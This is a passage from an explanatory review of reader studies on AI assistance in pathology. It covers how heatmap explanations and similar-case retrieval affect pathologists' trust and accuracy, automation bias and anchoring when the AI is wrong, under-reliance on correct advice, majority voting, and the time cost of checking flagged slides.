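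Some details of the display make the preference for Grad-CAM++ harder to interpret. Most pathologists preferred heatmaps for one Gleason pattern at a time to heatmaps that combined all the patterns. The software showed each pattern's heatmap only on tiles where the AI gave that pattern a probability of at least 0.3. On accurately graded slides, a pattern 4 heatmap would therefore roughly coincide with pattern 4 tissue even if the shading inside each tile were meaningless. A high score for marking the regions of interest is evidence that the heatmaps are plausible, but it may partly reflect the AI's grading rather than the shading.

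The pathologists also found it hard to tell the AI's answer from its explanation. The combined heatmap ran from blue to red, with red marking the areas that most influenced the AI. But pathologists usually associate red with malignancy, and the view showing the AI's patterns used red for pattern 5, the most aggressive cancer. A benign gland that strongly influenced the AI could therefore appear in red too.

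The study's combined Grad-CAM heatmap was inverted by mistake, so it highlighted the areas that mattered least, but Grad-CAM still ranked second of the five methods. Manz and colleagues take this as a sign that pathologists like broad highlights. It also suggests that a heatmap can be popular while highlighting the wrong tissue. However, the pathologists also had the single-pattern version, which was correct, and they preferred it in 33 of the 44 evaluations, so some may have noticed that something was wrong with the combined heatmap.

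### Similar cases and rising confidence

*Accurate and Scalable Multimodal Pathology Retrieval via Attentive Vision-Language Alignment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested PathSearch, a tool that finds earlier slides resembling the one on the screen. Unlike the Augsburg study, this test measured diagnoses. Four pathologists checked 25 lymph node slides for breast cancer metastases and sorted 25 liver cancer slides into four grades. They first read all 50 slides alone, then read them again after a one-month washout, with the five slides most similar to each as reference cases.

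| | Liver cancer grade | Lymph node metastasis |
|---|---|---|
| First early-career reader, accuracy | 0.44 → 0.72 | 0.76 → 0.80 |
| Second early-career reader, accuracy | 0.48 → 0.92 | 0.92 → 0.88 |
| Mid-career reader, accuracy | 0.56 → 0.72 | 0.96 → 1.00 |
| Senior reader, accuracy | 0.56 → 0.88 | 0.76 → 0.96 |
| Mean accuracy | 0.51 → 0.81 | 0.85 → 0.91 |
| Mean reader confidence | 7.40 → 8.01 | 8.13 → 8.87 |

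All four pathologists became more confident on both tasks, and accuracy also rose in seven of the eight comparisons. In the eighth, accuracy fell from 0.92 to 0.88, a difference of one slide.

On average, accuracy rose by 30 percentage points in liver cancer grading and by 6 in metastasis detection, yet confidence rose slightly more in metastasis detection (by 0.74, compared with 0.61). This suggests that the size of the rise in confidence was a poor guide to how much the reference cases had improved accuracy, but the finding is tentative because the study had only four readers.

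Similar cases can also mislead. In a separate test on 898 lymph node slides, the majority tumour status among the five most similar slides was correct 84.1% of the time, so a pathologist who followed the majority would have been wrong on about one slide in six. Wang and colleagues leave the tool's effect on patterns of error to larger studies.

The large gain in liver cancer grading may partly reflect local grading habits. All the liver slides came from one hospital, and in the paper's main tests the software searched the other slides from the same set. If the readers also received cases from that hospital, they could have learned how its pathologists distinguish the grades, which would raise their scores against that hospital's labels. The study can't separate this effect from better recognition of the tissue. It also didn't test showing readers only a proposed diagnosis, which might have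 helped as much as the five cases.

### The wider pattern in medical imaging

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations. Most concerned X-rays, MRI and other scans, and only a few involved pathology. The table shows the direction of the results in studies that explicitly measured each outcome.

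| Outcome | Studies | Better | Mixed | No effect | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

In the second row, explanations appear to improve decisions about as often as they raise trust. This doesn't necessarily contradict the paradox, because the review accepts either AI without an explanation or no AI at all as the baseline. If the baseline is no AI, the improvement may come entirely from the AI's answer.

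One of the review's main examples of improvement is a study by Jin and colleagues (2024), in which 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours on MRI. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's answer and 88.5% with the answer plus a heatmap. The review cites the rise from 82.5% to 88.5% as a benefit, but 5.2 of the six points came with the AI's answer alone, and the 0.8-point gain after adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. The review also counts Manz and colleagues' study among those that measured decisions, although that study collected only ratings and rankings.

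Sorting the review's heatmap studies by baseline gives a different picture. Three of them compared an explanation with the answer alone:

- Jin and colleagues found no significant further gain from the heatmap.
- Natali and colleagues (2023) found no improvement when 16 orthopaedists saw coloured heatmaps as well as the AI's predictions.
- Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) found that 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer were less accurate with more detailed explanations than with the simplest AI display.

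By contrast, two small before-and-after studies, one with four clinicians and the other with nine, reported better accuracy with AI and explanations together. Because they tested the two in combination, the gain can't be attributed to the explanations. AI with explanations also doesn't always improve on unassisted reading. When 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps during routine work with chest X-rays, they did not change their diagnoses.

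Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in similar cases and counterfactuals, because these make clinicians compare alternatives. In the strongest counterfactual study they reviewed, which randomised 118 people, counterfactuals led to better understanding and higher trust than heatmaps did. However, the participants were not medical experts, and higher trust does not necessarily mean more accurate diagnosis. Across the review, the median study had ten clinicians, and about three fifths of the studies had a high risk of bias.

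### No AI, the answer, and the answer with an explanation

To measure the effect of an explanation, an experiment needs three conditions. Pathologists read some slides without AI, some with the AI's answer, and some with the same answer plus an explanation. The difference between the first two conditions is the effect of the answer, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the explanation. Some of the AI's answers must be wrong, and researchers should analyse the correct and wrong answers separately. Otherwise, a gain on the many correct answers could hide a loss on the few wrong ones.

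Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) used these three conditions in an ultrasound study, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*. Nine sonographers and one doctor estimated fetal age from 65 images in each stage. The explanations matched parts of each image with parts of earlier images for which the fetal age was known.

| | No AI | AI answer | Answer and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
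| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Reader confidence (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1–5) | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |
| Estimates that agreed with the AI | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |

The AI's answer clearly reduced the error. The explanation raised reader confidence but had no significant effect on error, trust or reliance. With ten participants, the result is compatible with the explanation making estimates anywhere from about four days worse to seven days better, so it doesn't rule out an effect. Individual responses also varied widely. With explanations, one participant's agreement with the AI rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%.

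The explanation always came last in this study, as in Jin and colleagues' study, so practice could account for some of the change. Randomising the order would avoid this.

No reader study of tissue slides appears to have included all three conditions. Gu and colleagues compared xPath with a plain viewer, and Xu and colleagues compared BRAVE's whole display with unassisted reading. *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology* (2024) studied appropriate reliance, but it tested group decisions instead of explanations, partly because explanations take effort to understand. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) recorded what pathologists did when the AI was wrong, but it compared only reading with and without AI.

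A study testing whether explanations make pathologists more likely to follow wrong AI answers would need many wrong answers. Suppose pathologists follow 40% of wrong answers without an explanation and 50% with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the study would need nearly 400 readings of wrong answers in each condition, even if all the readings were independent. With 20 pathologists, each would have to see about 19 wrong answers per condition. If the AI is wrong on one slide in ten, each pathologist would have to read about 190 slides per condition.

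Researchers can reduce the workload by adding slides that the AI gets wrong. *Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (2024) included one wrong recommendation among the five patients in each condition. But pathologists who see errors often may become more suspicious than they would be at work. The errors should also be the model's own. If researchers replace a correct grade with a wrong one, the heatmap still comes from the calculation that produced the correct grade, so the experiment does not test what the explanation looks like when the model fails.

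A fourth condition could test whether the content of an explanation matters by giving some pathologists a heatmap that belongs to another slide or highlights tissue at random. If this heatmap raised trust as much as the real one did, pathologists would be responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content. The inverted Grad-CAM heatmap in Augsburg was an accidental and incomplete version of this test.

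### The paradox as an argument

The stronger form of the paradox, in which explanations do harm, depends on three premises:

1. An explanation raises a pathologist's trust in the AI's answer.
2. It raises trust about as much when the answer is wrong as when it is right.
3. Pathologists who trust an answer more are more likely to follow it.

The conclusion is that explanations make reliance less appropriate.

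The first premise has some support in pathology. In most of the Augsburg evaluations, pathologists agreed that explanations made the AI more trustworthy. The PathSearch readers became more confident in their own diagnoses, which is different from trusting a tool. No pathology study has compared trust in the same answers with and without an explanation. In the ultrasound study, trust did not rise, and some participants found the explanations confusing. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the explanations did not match how the participants made their own estimates. An explanation may therefore have to look familiar to increase trust, which fits the preferences of the pathologists in Evans and colleagues' study and the Augsburg study.

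The second premise has no direct evidence in pathology, because Manz and colleagues used slides that the AI had mostly graded correctly. Evidence from outside pathology is mixed. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment in which 41 participants were 9.8 times more likely to trust an AI when it came with a misleading explanation, although its wrong decisions were the same. One small study in Ud Din and colleagues' review found that explanations raised six clinicians' confidence in both correct and incorrect predictions. In *Fool Me Once* (2024), written explanations led 85 healthcare practitioners to over-rely on the AI when analysing chest X-rays.

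By contrast, AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a study by Pesapane and colleagues in which heatmaps made radiologists less likely to follow wrong AI output. When radiologists saw the AI's output after making their own assessment, wrong output led them to change that assessment in 33.9% of cases without heatmaps and 17.2% with them. If this result also holds for pathologists, the second premise is false for at least some explanations.

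A heatmap could provide this protection by exposing an irrelevant cue. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology*, a review, gives the example of a model that focuses on a tissue fold or a scanner artefact. A pathologist who sees the fold highlighted has good reason to doubt the answer, if the heatmap is faithful to the model. This works less well when the AI looks at the right tissue but misreads it. If the AI grades well-formed glands as pattern 4 because they were cut at an angle, the heatmap will highlight them just as it would highlight real pattern 4. Many disputes in Gleason grading are of this kind, so protection seen in radiology may not carry over.

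The third premise is plausible but not guaranteed. Trust is only one influence on what a person does, and in Nicolson and colleagues' study, agreement with the AI barely changed when explanations appeared. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes a rival view from Vasconcelos and colleagues, who regard over-reliance as a choice. In their view, people follow the AI blindly when checking it takes more effort than avoiding a possible mistake seems to be worth. In their experiments, explanations that were easier to understand reduced over-reliance because they made checking easier. A simple explanation could therefore raise trust and still lead to more checking.

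### Trust in an accurate tool

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because more trust makes pathologists follow more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Defenders of explanations can argue that many pathologists trust accurate tools too little, and that anything that persuades them to follow good advice will benefit patients.

A simple calculation supports this argument. Suppose each biopsy has two possible diagnoses, and a pathologist and an AI disagree on 100 biopsies. The AI is right on 80 of them and the pathologist on the other 20.

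| How often the pathologist follows the AI | Errors corrected | New errors | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 40 | 10 | +30 |
| 70% of the time, whether it is right or wrong | 56 | 14 | +42 |
| 70% when it is right, 30% when it is wrong | 56 | 6 | +50 |

An explanation that moves the pathologist from the first row to the second has not helped her tell right answers from wrong ones. Her reliance still becomes more appropriate overall. She makes four more errors because of the AI but corrects 16 more of her own, so she responds correctly to 62 of the 100 disagreements instead of 50.

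The general rule for the first two rows is:

net gain = share followed × (cases only the AI gets right − cases only the pathologist gets right)

The difference in brackets is positive only if the AI is more accurate than the pathologist. Suppose that, out of 1,000 biopsies, the AI is right on 900 and the pathologist on 950. The difference is then −50, even though an AI with 90% accuracy sounds trustworthy. A pathologist who follows the AI in 50% of disagreements makes 25 fewer correct diagnoses than one working alone, and one who follows it in 70% makes 35 fewer. The same explanation could therefore make a general pathologist who seldom grades prostate cancer more accurate and a specialist less accurate.

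The balance can also change from slide to slide. Olsson and colleagues' AI, for example, was much less accurate on rare tissues than on ordinary biopsies. An explanation that raises trust equally on both encourages pathologists to follow the AI both where it is usually right and where it often fails. An average gain in accuracy would hide the harm to patients with unusual disease.

Simply trusting the AI more can raise a pathologist's accuracy to the AI's level but no higher. To exceed that level, a pathologist has to trust the AI selectively, as in the third row. Most of Bulten and colleagues' readers did so when shown outlines and a grade, without an explanation of the model's reasoning.

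If a tool deserves trust because it is accurate, its developers can demonstrate that accuracy directly. Nicolson and colleagues quote critics of explainable AI who recommend rigorous validation for this reason. A hospital could test the tool on its own slides and tell its pathologists how often it was right for each grade and on rare tissues. These figures would raise trust where the tool performs well and lower it where it performs badly, which a persuasive heatmap may not do.

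## How pathologists respond when the AI is wrong

A pathologist has to notice when an AI tool fails in order to trust it selectively. In reader studies, pathologists reject some of the AI's wrong answers and follow others. They also reject a good deal of correct advice.

### Automation bias, anchoring and false confirmation

Automation bias means giving up a correct judgment, or failing to look further, because of wrong AI output. A pathologist makes a commission error when she adopts a wrong answer from the AI, and an omission error when she overlooks something because the AI did not flag it. To measure commission errors, researchers record her diagnosis with and without the AI, then count the cases in which she was right alone but wrong after seeing incorrect AI advice. These cases are called negative consultations. In a positive consultation, correct AI advice leads her to fix her own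 mistake.

For numerical answers, researchers measure anchoring, the pull of the AI's value, as the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first estimate) ÷ (AI's value − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in a region are tumour cells, the AI says 70%, and she settles on 55%. She has moved 15 of the 30 points towards the AI, so the weight is 15 ÷ 30 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it fully. If she had moved away from the AI, to 25%, the weight would be −0.5. The formula breaks down when the AI agrees with the first estimate, because the divisor is then zero. Some researchers prefer a measure that always lies between 0 and 1:

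relative reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

This also gives 0.5 for the move to 55%. But it gives 0.25 for the move to 25%, which hides that she moved in the opposite direction.

A weight of 0.5, which averages the two estimates, is sensible if the pathologist and the AI are equally accurate and their errors are independent. In the example, moving from 40% to 55% cuts the pathologist's error from 25 points to 10 if the true figure is 65%, but raises it from 2 points to 17 if the true figure is 38%. Anchoring does harm when people give bad advice nearly as much weight as good advice.

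In false confirmation, wrong AI output reinforces a wrong human opinion. If a pathologist misreads well-formed glands as pattern 4 and the AI makes the same mistake, she has less reason to look again. This is hard to measure because her diagnosis doesn't change. Researchers have to rely on indirect signs, such as higher reader confidence when the AI shares the error.

### Right and wrong predictions in liver cancer

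Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, showed early on that wrong predictions can lower pathologists' accuracy. Eleven pathologists classified 80 slides as one of two liver cancers, hepatocellular carcinoma or cholangiocarcinoma. The distinction affects treatment because a liver transplant is an accepted option for hepatocellular carcinoma but often unsuitable for cholangiocarcinoma. Each pathologist read every slide with and without assistance, at least two weeks apart. With assistance, the pathologist uploaded a chosen patch of tumour, and the AI returned a probability for each cancer and a heatmap.

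The pathologists were right in 89.8% of readings without the AI and 91.4% with it, a net gain of 14 correct diagnoses in 880 that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). The average gain was small because assistance had opposite effects, multiplying the odds of a correct diagnosis by 4.3 when the AI was right and cutting them to about a quarter when it was wrong.

A pathologist who is right 90% of the time alone has odds of 9 to 1 of being right. Correct advice would raise those odds to about 39 to 1, or 97%, and wrong advice would lower them to about 2.3 to 1, or 69%. One wrong prediction would therefore lower accuracy nearly three times as much as one correct prediction would raise it, so the AI would have to be right on about 73% of slides to keep the pathologist's average accuracy at 90%. The AI in the study was right on 84%. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the slides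 the AI gets wrong are probably harder for pathologists too.

Both effects held at every level of experience and for both easy and difficult tumours. Kiani and colleagues also report a significant gain in an analysis of nine of the 11 pathologists. It excludes two who did not fit the study's experience categories. Their combined accuracy fell from 96.9% to 93.1% with the AI, so the result for all 11 is safer to use.

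### Rescued and induced errors

Counting corrections and new errors separately for each reader can show this trade-off. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology*, which tested LitePath, a pathology model small enough to run on a cheap, low-power computer. Two junior and two senior pathologists classified 120 lung cases as primary lung cancer or a metastasis from elsewhere. They read each case with and without LitePath, four weeks apart. An error is rescued if the pathologist got the case wrong without the AI and right with it, and induced if the reverse happened.

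| Reader | Right without AI | Rescued errors | Induced errors | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior 1 | 94 of 120 | 25 | 9 | 110 of 120 |
| Junior 2 | 92 of 120 | 27 | 8 | 111 of 120 |
| Senior 1 | 111 of 120 | 8 | 2 | 117 of 120 |
| Senior 2 | 113 of 120 | 7 | 2 | 118 of 120 |

Using LitePath corrected 67 of the four readers' errors and introduced 21 new ones, for a net gain of 46 correct diagnoses. Accuracy alone would not show the new errors. With LitePath, the junior readers misdiagnosed 9% of the cases they got right without it, compared with 2% for the seniors.

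The word "induced" may overstate the AI's role. Cai and colleagues counted every change from right to wrong, regardless of LitePath's answer. As in the Dutch grading study, some changes may be ordinary variation between readings, and junior readers may vary more. Two of the four also read with AI first, so their counts compare two separate readings and do not record a change of mind.

### Twenty-eight experts estimate tumour cells

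A German-led group tied new errors more closely to wrong advice in a single experiment, which it analysed in three papers. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) counted negative consultations. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) tested for false confirmation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) added analyses of anchoring and the role of experience. The papers share the same participants, images and procedure, so they do not replicate one another.

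The 28 participants were 25 pathologists, two residents and one non-physician member of a pathology team. They estimated the tumour cell percentage in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week washout, with AI. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown and blurred once three quarters of the time had passed. Participants faced realistic errors because the AI was a working model, whose cell detections were very accurate on about half of the images and often wrong on the rest.

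The screen showed the AI's percentage and two prototypes from the same image: the cell the AI classified most confidently as tumour and the one it classified most confidently as non-tumour. Participants could also switch on coloured dots marking every detected cell. They received an explanation but no confidence value. Everyone saw the prototypes in the AI round, so the experiment can't show whether the prototypes affected reliance on the AI, though Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that they may have increased it.

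| Average error, in percentage points | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Ten-second countdown | 15.3 | 12.2 |

The overall gain was statistically significant, although some of it may have come from practice, because the AI round always came second.

To count negative consultations, the team treated an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the reference value, and otherwise as wrong. They chose 25% because it is the share of tumour cells required for direct DNA sequencing.

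The 28 experts made 560 estimates with AI. In 38 of them (6.8%), an expert who had been right alone followed wrong advice to the wrong side of the 25% cutoff. The papers report this as a 7% automation bias rate. In another 29, correct advice led an expert to fix an error. Following the AI across the cutoff therefore created nine more errors than it removed, even though the average error fell. The difference is too small to establish net harm (p ≈ 0.3), but the counts show that estimates can become more accurate on average without leading to better decisions about which samples to test.

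The rule also counts a change from 24% to 26% as a full reversal, so some of the 38 may be small, ordinary differences between two attempts.

### Seven per cent of what?

The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, so it doesn't measure how likely a wrong AI answer is to mislead a pathologist. In many of those estimates the AI was right, and in others the expert was already wrong, and neither kind can produce a negative consultation. Measuring that likelihood requires counting only the cases in which the AI was wrong and the expert was right alone. The three papers don't report that number.

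In a larger study of lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, eight pathologists made 5,264 AI-assisted readings. The model was wrong in 120 of them. In 12 of those 120, the pathologist had been right without AI but gave the model's wrong answer with it. That is 10% of the readings in which the model was wrong, but about 0.2% of all AI-assisted readings.

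| Denominator | Readings | Correct diagnoses lost to wrong AI output |
|---|---|---|
| All AI-assisted readings | 5,264 | 0.2% |
| Readings in which the AI was wrong | 120 | 10% |
| AI wrong, pathologist right without it | At most 39 | At least 31% |

The figure of 39 is an upper limit because the pathologist had already been wrong in at least 81 of the 120 readings. All three percentages describe the same 12 errors. The first is the most relevant to a hospital that wants to know how often the tool will cause a misdiagnosis. It is very low because this model was seldom wrong. The last measures how well pathologists resist wrong advice, and they did much worse on it.

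Counting how often pathologists agree with a wrong answer can also overstate the AI's influence. The final diagnosis matched the wrong output in 93 of the 120 readings, but in 81 of those the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. Some of the 81 may involve false confirmation. Others are probably slides that mislead both people and models, and that the pathologist would have misread anyway.

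### Anchoring, time pressure and experience

In the tumour cell experiment, relative reliance averaged 0.51, so the final estimate typically lay about halfway between the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The experts gave bad advice less weight than good advice, but it still influenced them. In a regression, the AI's value had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away.

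This comparison probably makes the experts seem better at judging the AI's advice than they are. If an expert's careless first estimate is far too low, the AI's value will usually be closer to the truth, and a second look would bring the expert closer too, even without the AI. In the data, this correction looks the same as a wise decision to follow good advice.

Relative reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase. Negative consultations were equally frequent in both conditions, at 19 in 280 estimates. They appeared more serious with the countdown, when their average error was 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But with only 19 such estimates in each condition and a wide spread, chance could easily explain the difference (p ≈ 0.2 on a simple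 t-test). A countdown for each image also differs from the usual pressure in a laboratory, which comes from the number of cases waiting.

More experienced participants relied less on the AI. Relative reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up through four experience bands, from under five years to over 15. The gap between the lowest and highest bands would then be 0.18, but only two participants were in the lowest. The team also measured self-efficacy, or belief in one's own ability, by participants' confidence in their unassisted estimates. Its effect was smaller and borderline, and each extra point on a five-point scale was associated with a drop of 0.03 in relative reliance (p = 0.050).

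Confidence in the assisted estimates had the opposite association. Each additional point went with a 0.08 rise in reliance. Confident people may rely on the AI more, or people may feel more confident because their answer ended up close to the AI's. Lower reliance is not necessarily better, because an expert who moves less towards the AI's answer also gains less when the AI is right.

### When the expert and the AI share an error

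Rosbach and colleagues looked for false confirmation in cases where an expert's first and final estimates were both more than five points off. In 78 of these cases, the AI's value was within 15 points of the first estimate and wrong in the same direction. In 139 others, it was more than 15 points from the first estimate.

| | AI shared the error | AI's value was far away |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on own first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
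| Weight on AI's value | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Relative reliance | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Reader confidence (1–5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

The team concludes that experts give more weight to wrong advice when it agrees with their own mistake. The regression weights in the first column only weakly support this, because a regression has trouble separating the influence of two nearly equal numbers. Relative reliance, which avoids that problem, differed by only 0.06. The first group also leaves out experts who noticed the shared error and corrected it, because it includes only cases in which the final estimate stayed wrong in the same direction as the AI.

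The difference in reader confidence is more troubling, because a pathologist who feels sure of a wrong answer is less likely to order another test or ask a colleague. Her confidence may still be reasonable, since she can't know that she and the AI are both wrong. Some images may also have looked easy, which would raise both confidence and agreement with the AI.

Contrary to the team's expectations, false confirmation appeared weaker under time pressure, but this may only reflect the rise in reliance on the AI. The team measured how much of the original gap between the expert and the AI remained in the final answer, and that share fell from 0.65 without the countdown to 0.56 with it. Raising the weight on advice from 0.35 to 0.44 would produce exactly that change, whether or not the AI had confirmed an error.

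### Missed carcinomas of the larynx

The French study *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* shows what negative consultations can mean for patients. Eight pathologists from different hospitals classified 115 biopsies of the larynx as no dysplasia, low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia or invasive carcinoma. Dysplasia is abnormal growth that may develop into cancer. No immunohistochemical stain separates these categories, so pathologists can't use one to check the AI's answer.

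The AI was an attention model trained on 1,949 slides from one Paris hospital. It displayed the predicted category, a confidence percentage, a high- or low-confidence label, and an attention map that the pathologist could switch on. The confidence percentage came from the gap between the model's two highest probabilities. Each pathologist read all the slides with and without AI, in random order and at least two weeks apart. Two specialists set the reference standard.

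Overall, assistance raised sensitivity for carcinoma from 82.7% to 88.8%, reducing missed carcinomas from 54 to 35 in 312 readings. The pathologists also corrected all three cases in which the AI had misclassified high-grade dysplasia as carcinoma, although two of those predictions had a high confidence score.

The model missed six of the 39 carcinomas. Pathologists read those six slides 48 times with the model's wrong answer on the screen, recognising the carcinoma in 29 readings and missing it in 19. Five of the 19 misses, spread over four slides, were induced misses, meaning that the same pathologist had found the carcinoma without AI. All six slides were unusual, for example because the blade had cut the tissue at an angle or because normal tissue covered the tumour.

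The consequences varied by reader. One head and neck specialist accepted the AI's answer of high-grade dysplasia, and another rejected its answer of low-grade dysplasia but chose high-grade dysplasia instead of carcinoma. Those mistakes are serious, but high-grade dysplasia would still prompt concern. A recently certified pathologist and a community pathologist without specialist experience accepted the AI's answers of low-grade dysplasia or no dysplasia, even though the screen labelled them low confidence.

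The study concludes that young pathologists are the most vulnerable to over-reliance and recommends that their training cover the limits of AI. That advice is sensible, but five readings by four people are very little evidence for a claim about age. The community pathologist's problem was a lack of specialist experience, which can affect older doctors too. The study also did not test whether training helps, or whether the pop-up alert it suggests for low-confidence predictions does.

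### Rejecting correct advice

In the French study, under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) caused 15 missed carcinomas, while automation bias caused five. In each of the 15 readings, the model correctly identified a carcinoma but the pathologist called it high-grade dysplasia. The model had high confidence in 12 of them. (The paper reports 35 missed carcinomas but explains only 34, these 15 and the 19 that the model also missed.) A hospital that warned its pathologists to distrust the AI because of this study might prevent some errors from automation bias but cause more from under-reliance.

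Two measures keep both problems in view. They use only the cases in which the pathologist's own answer and the AI's differ in correctness:

| Pathologist alone | AI | Right with AI | Wrong with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Correct reliance on the AI | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |

Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in the top row that end up right, and relative self-reliance is the same share for the bottom row. A pathologist who always follows the AI scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and one who always ignores it scores the reverse. Only someone who can tell right advice from wrong scores well on both. The measures leave out cases in which the pathologist and the AI are both wrong, so they don't cover false confirmation.

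Under-reliance also appeared in the tumour cell experiment. Rosbach and colleagues report that experts were largely unwilling to accept advice, right or wrong, that contradicted their own judgment about the 25% threshold. The experts followed such advice in only 67 of the 560 estimates.

In a related field, *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* tested doctors who inspect the oesophagus with a camera. They disregarded correct AI suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases, while correct suggestions led them to change a wrong decision to a right one in 8%. Non-experts were more likely than experts to benefit from correct advice, so experience may protect doctors from bad advice partly by making them resist advice in general.

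*Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management*, a review, describes a small study by Meyer in which pathologists were willing to trust AI regardless of its accuracy. The review also notes that some wrong output is harmless or even useful. In a study by Tolkach, pathologists regarded false alarms as helpful warnings because the alarms drew attention to areas that deserved another look and an extra stain. Such false alarms take time and an extra stain, but they are less serious than a missed carcinoma, which can delay treatment.

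### Majority votes among AI-assisted pathologists

Researchers have proposed many remedies for over-reliance but have tested few of them on pathologists. One remedy is cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice, for instance by showing it only on request. It has reduced over-reliance in other settings, but Hongyan Gu's group, which built Impetus and xPath, worries that it could also make doctors reject correct advice. The group tested a different approach in *Majority Voting of Doctors Improves Appropriateness of AI Reliance in Pathology*.

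The 32 participants, from ten US medical centres, were 18 board-certified pathologists, ten residents and four medical students. They searched 48 small images of meningioma for mitoses, first alone and then, after a three-month washout, with AI. The images contained 88 mitoses, which three doctors had identified using an antibody stain. The AI drew a box around each suspected mitosis. Participants could click on a box to see a Grad-CAM++ heatmap, confidence values and similar examples, but they did so for only about 15% of the boxes, and almost half the participants never did.

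The researchers simulated the votes afterwards on a computer. They drew an odd number of participants at random, kept only the cells that more than half of the group had marked, and repeated this 100 times for each group size. The participants never met or discussed a case.

| | One pathologist with AI | Three | Five | Nine | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative AI reliance | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.88 | – |
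| Relative self-reliance | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | – |
| Precision | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Precision is the share of marked cells that were mitoses, and recall is another name for sensitivity. Groups of three scored significantly higher than single readers on both reliance measures. Precision did not improve significantly until groups had five members, and recall did not improve significantly at any group size tested.

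Voting works because different people follow wrong advice on different cases. If each of three pathologists has an independent probability p of following a wrong answer, the majority follows it with probability 3p² − 2p³. Single readers followed wrong advice in about 26% of the relevant cases, which gives about 17% for a group of three and a relative self-reliance of 0.83. The observed value was 0.96. Part of the difference may arise because the study counted a cell towards a group's self-reliance only if the majority had judged it correctly without AI, which probably excluded many of the cells on which individuals were easiest to sway.

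By the same formula, if each pathologist follows a wrong answer 60% of the time, a majority of three will follow it 65% of the time. Voting therefore offers little protection on slides that mislead most people in the same way, such as many of those the lung model got wrong.

The study also gave participants an advantage in the AI round. After the first round, each received a report showing where their marks differed from the correct answers, and could consult it for two weeks. Some of what looks like good use of the AI may be learning from this report, especially among the residents and students. Such learning would affect single readers and groups alike, so it does not explain why groups did better.

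The AI alone had higher precision than any group in the table and about the same recall as a group of three, so adding three pathologists to the AI would not have improved accuracy on these images. Voting would be more valuable with a weaker model or on unfamiliar slides, but the study did not test either.

Voting also takes a lot of working time. One participant needed about 23 minutes to read the 48 images with AI, so a group of three used about 70 minutes and a group of nine about three and a half hours, not counting coordination. Few laboratories could spare this much time for every slide. The researchers suggest groups of three when both the AI and the pathologists are confident, and larger groups for harder cases. Even groups of three would triple the reading work on routine cases, so a laboratory short of pathologists would probably have to reserve voting for a few difficult decisions.

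## Time, workflow and the cost of checking AI output

Checking a spot the AI has marked takes a pathologist moments, but finding a cancer it missed means searching all the slides that appear clear. This difference limits how much time AI can save and affects when a pathologist should see the output and which explanations are worth opening.

### A batch of 1,000 slides

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 slides, 100 of them with cancer, and a tool with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The tool flags 95 of the cancers and 90 of the 900 benign slides. Suppose also that a pathologist takes 20 seconds to judge a flagged slide and a minute to search an unflagged one.

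| | Slides | Cancers among them | Total time | Time per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 185 | 95 | 1 h 2 min | 39 s |
| Unflagged | 815 | 5 | 13 h 35 min | 2 h 43 min |

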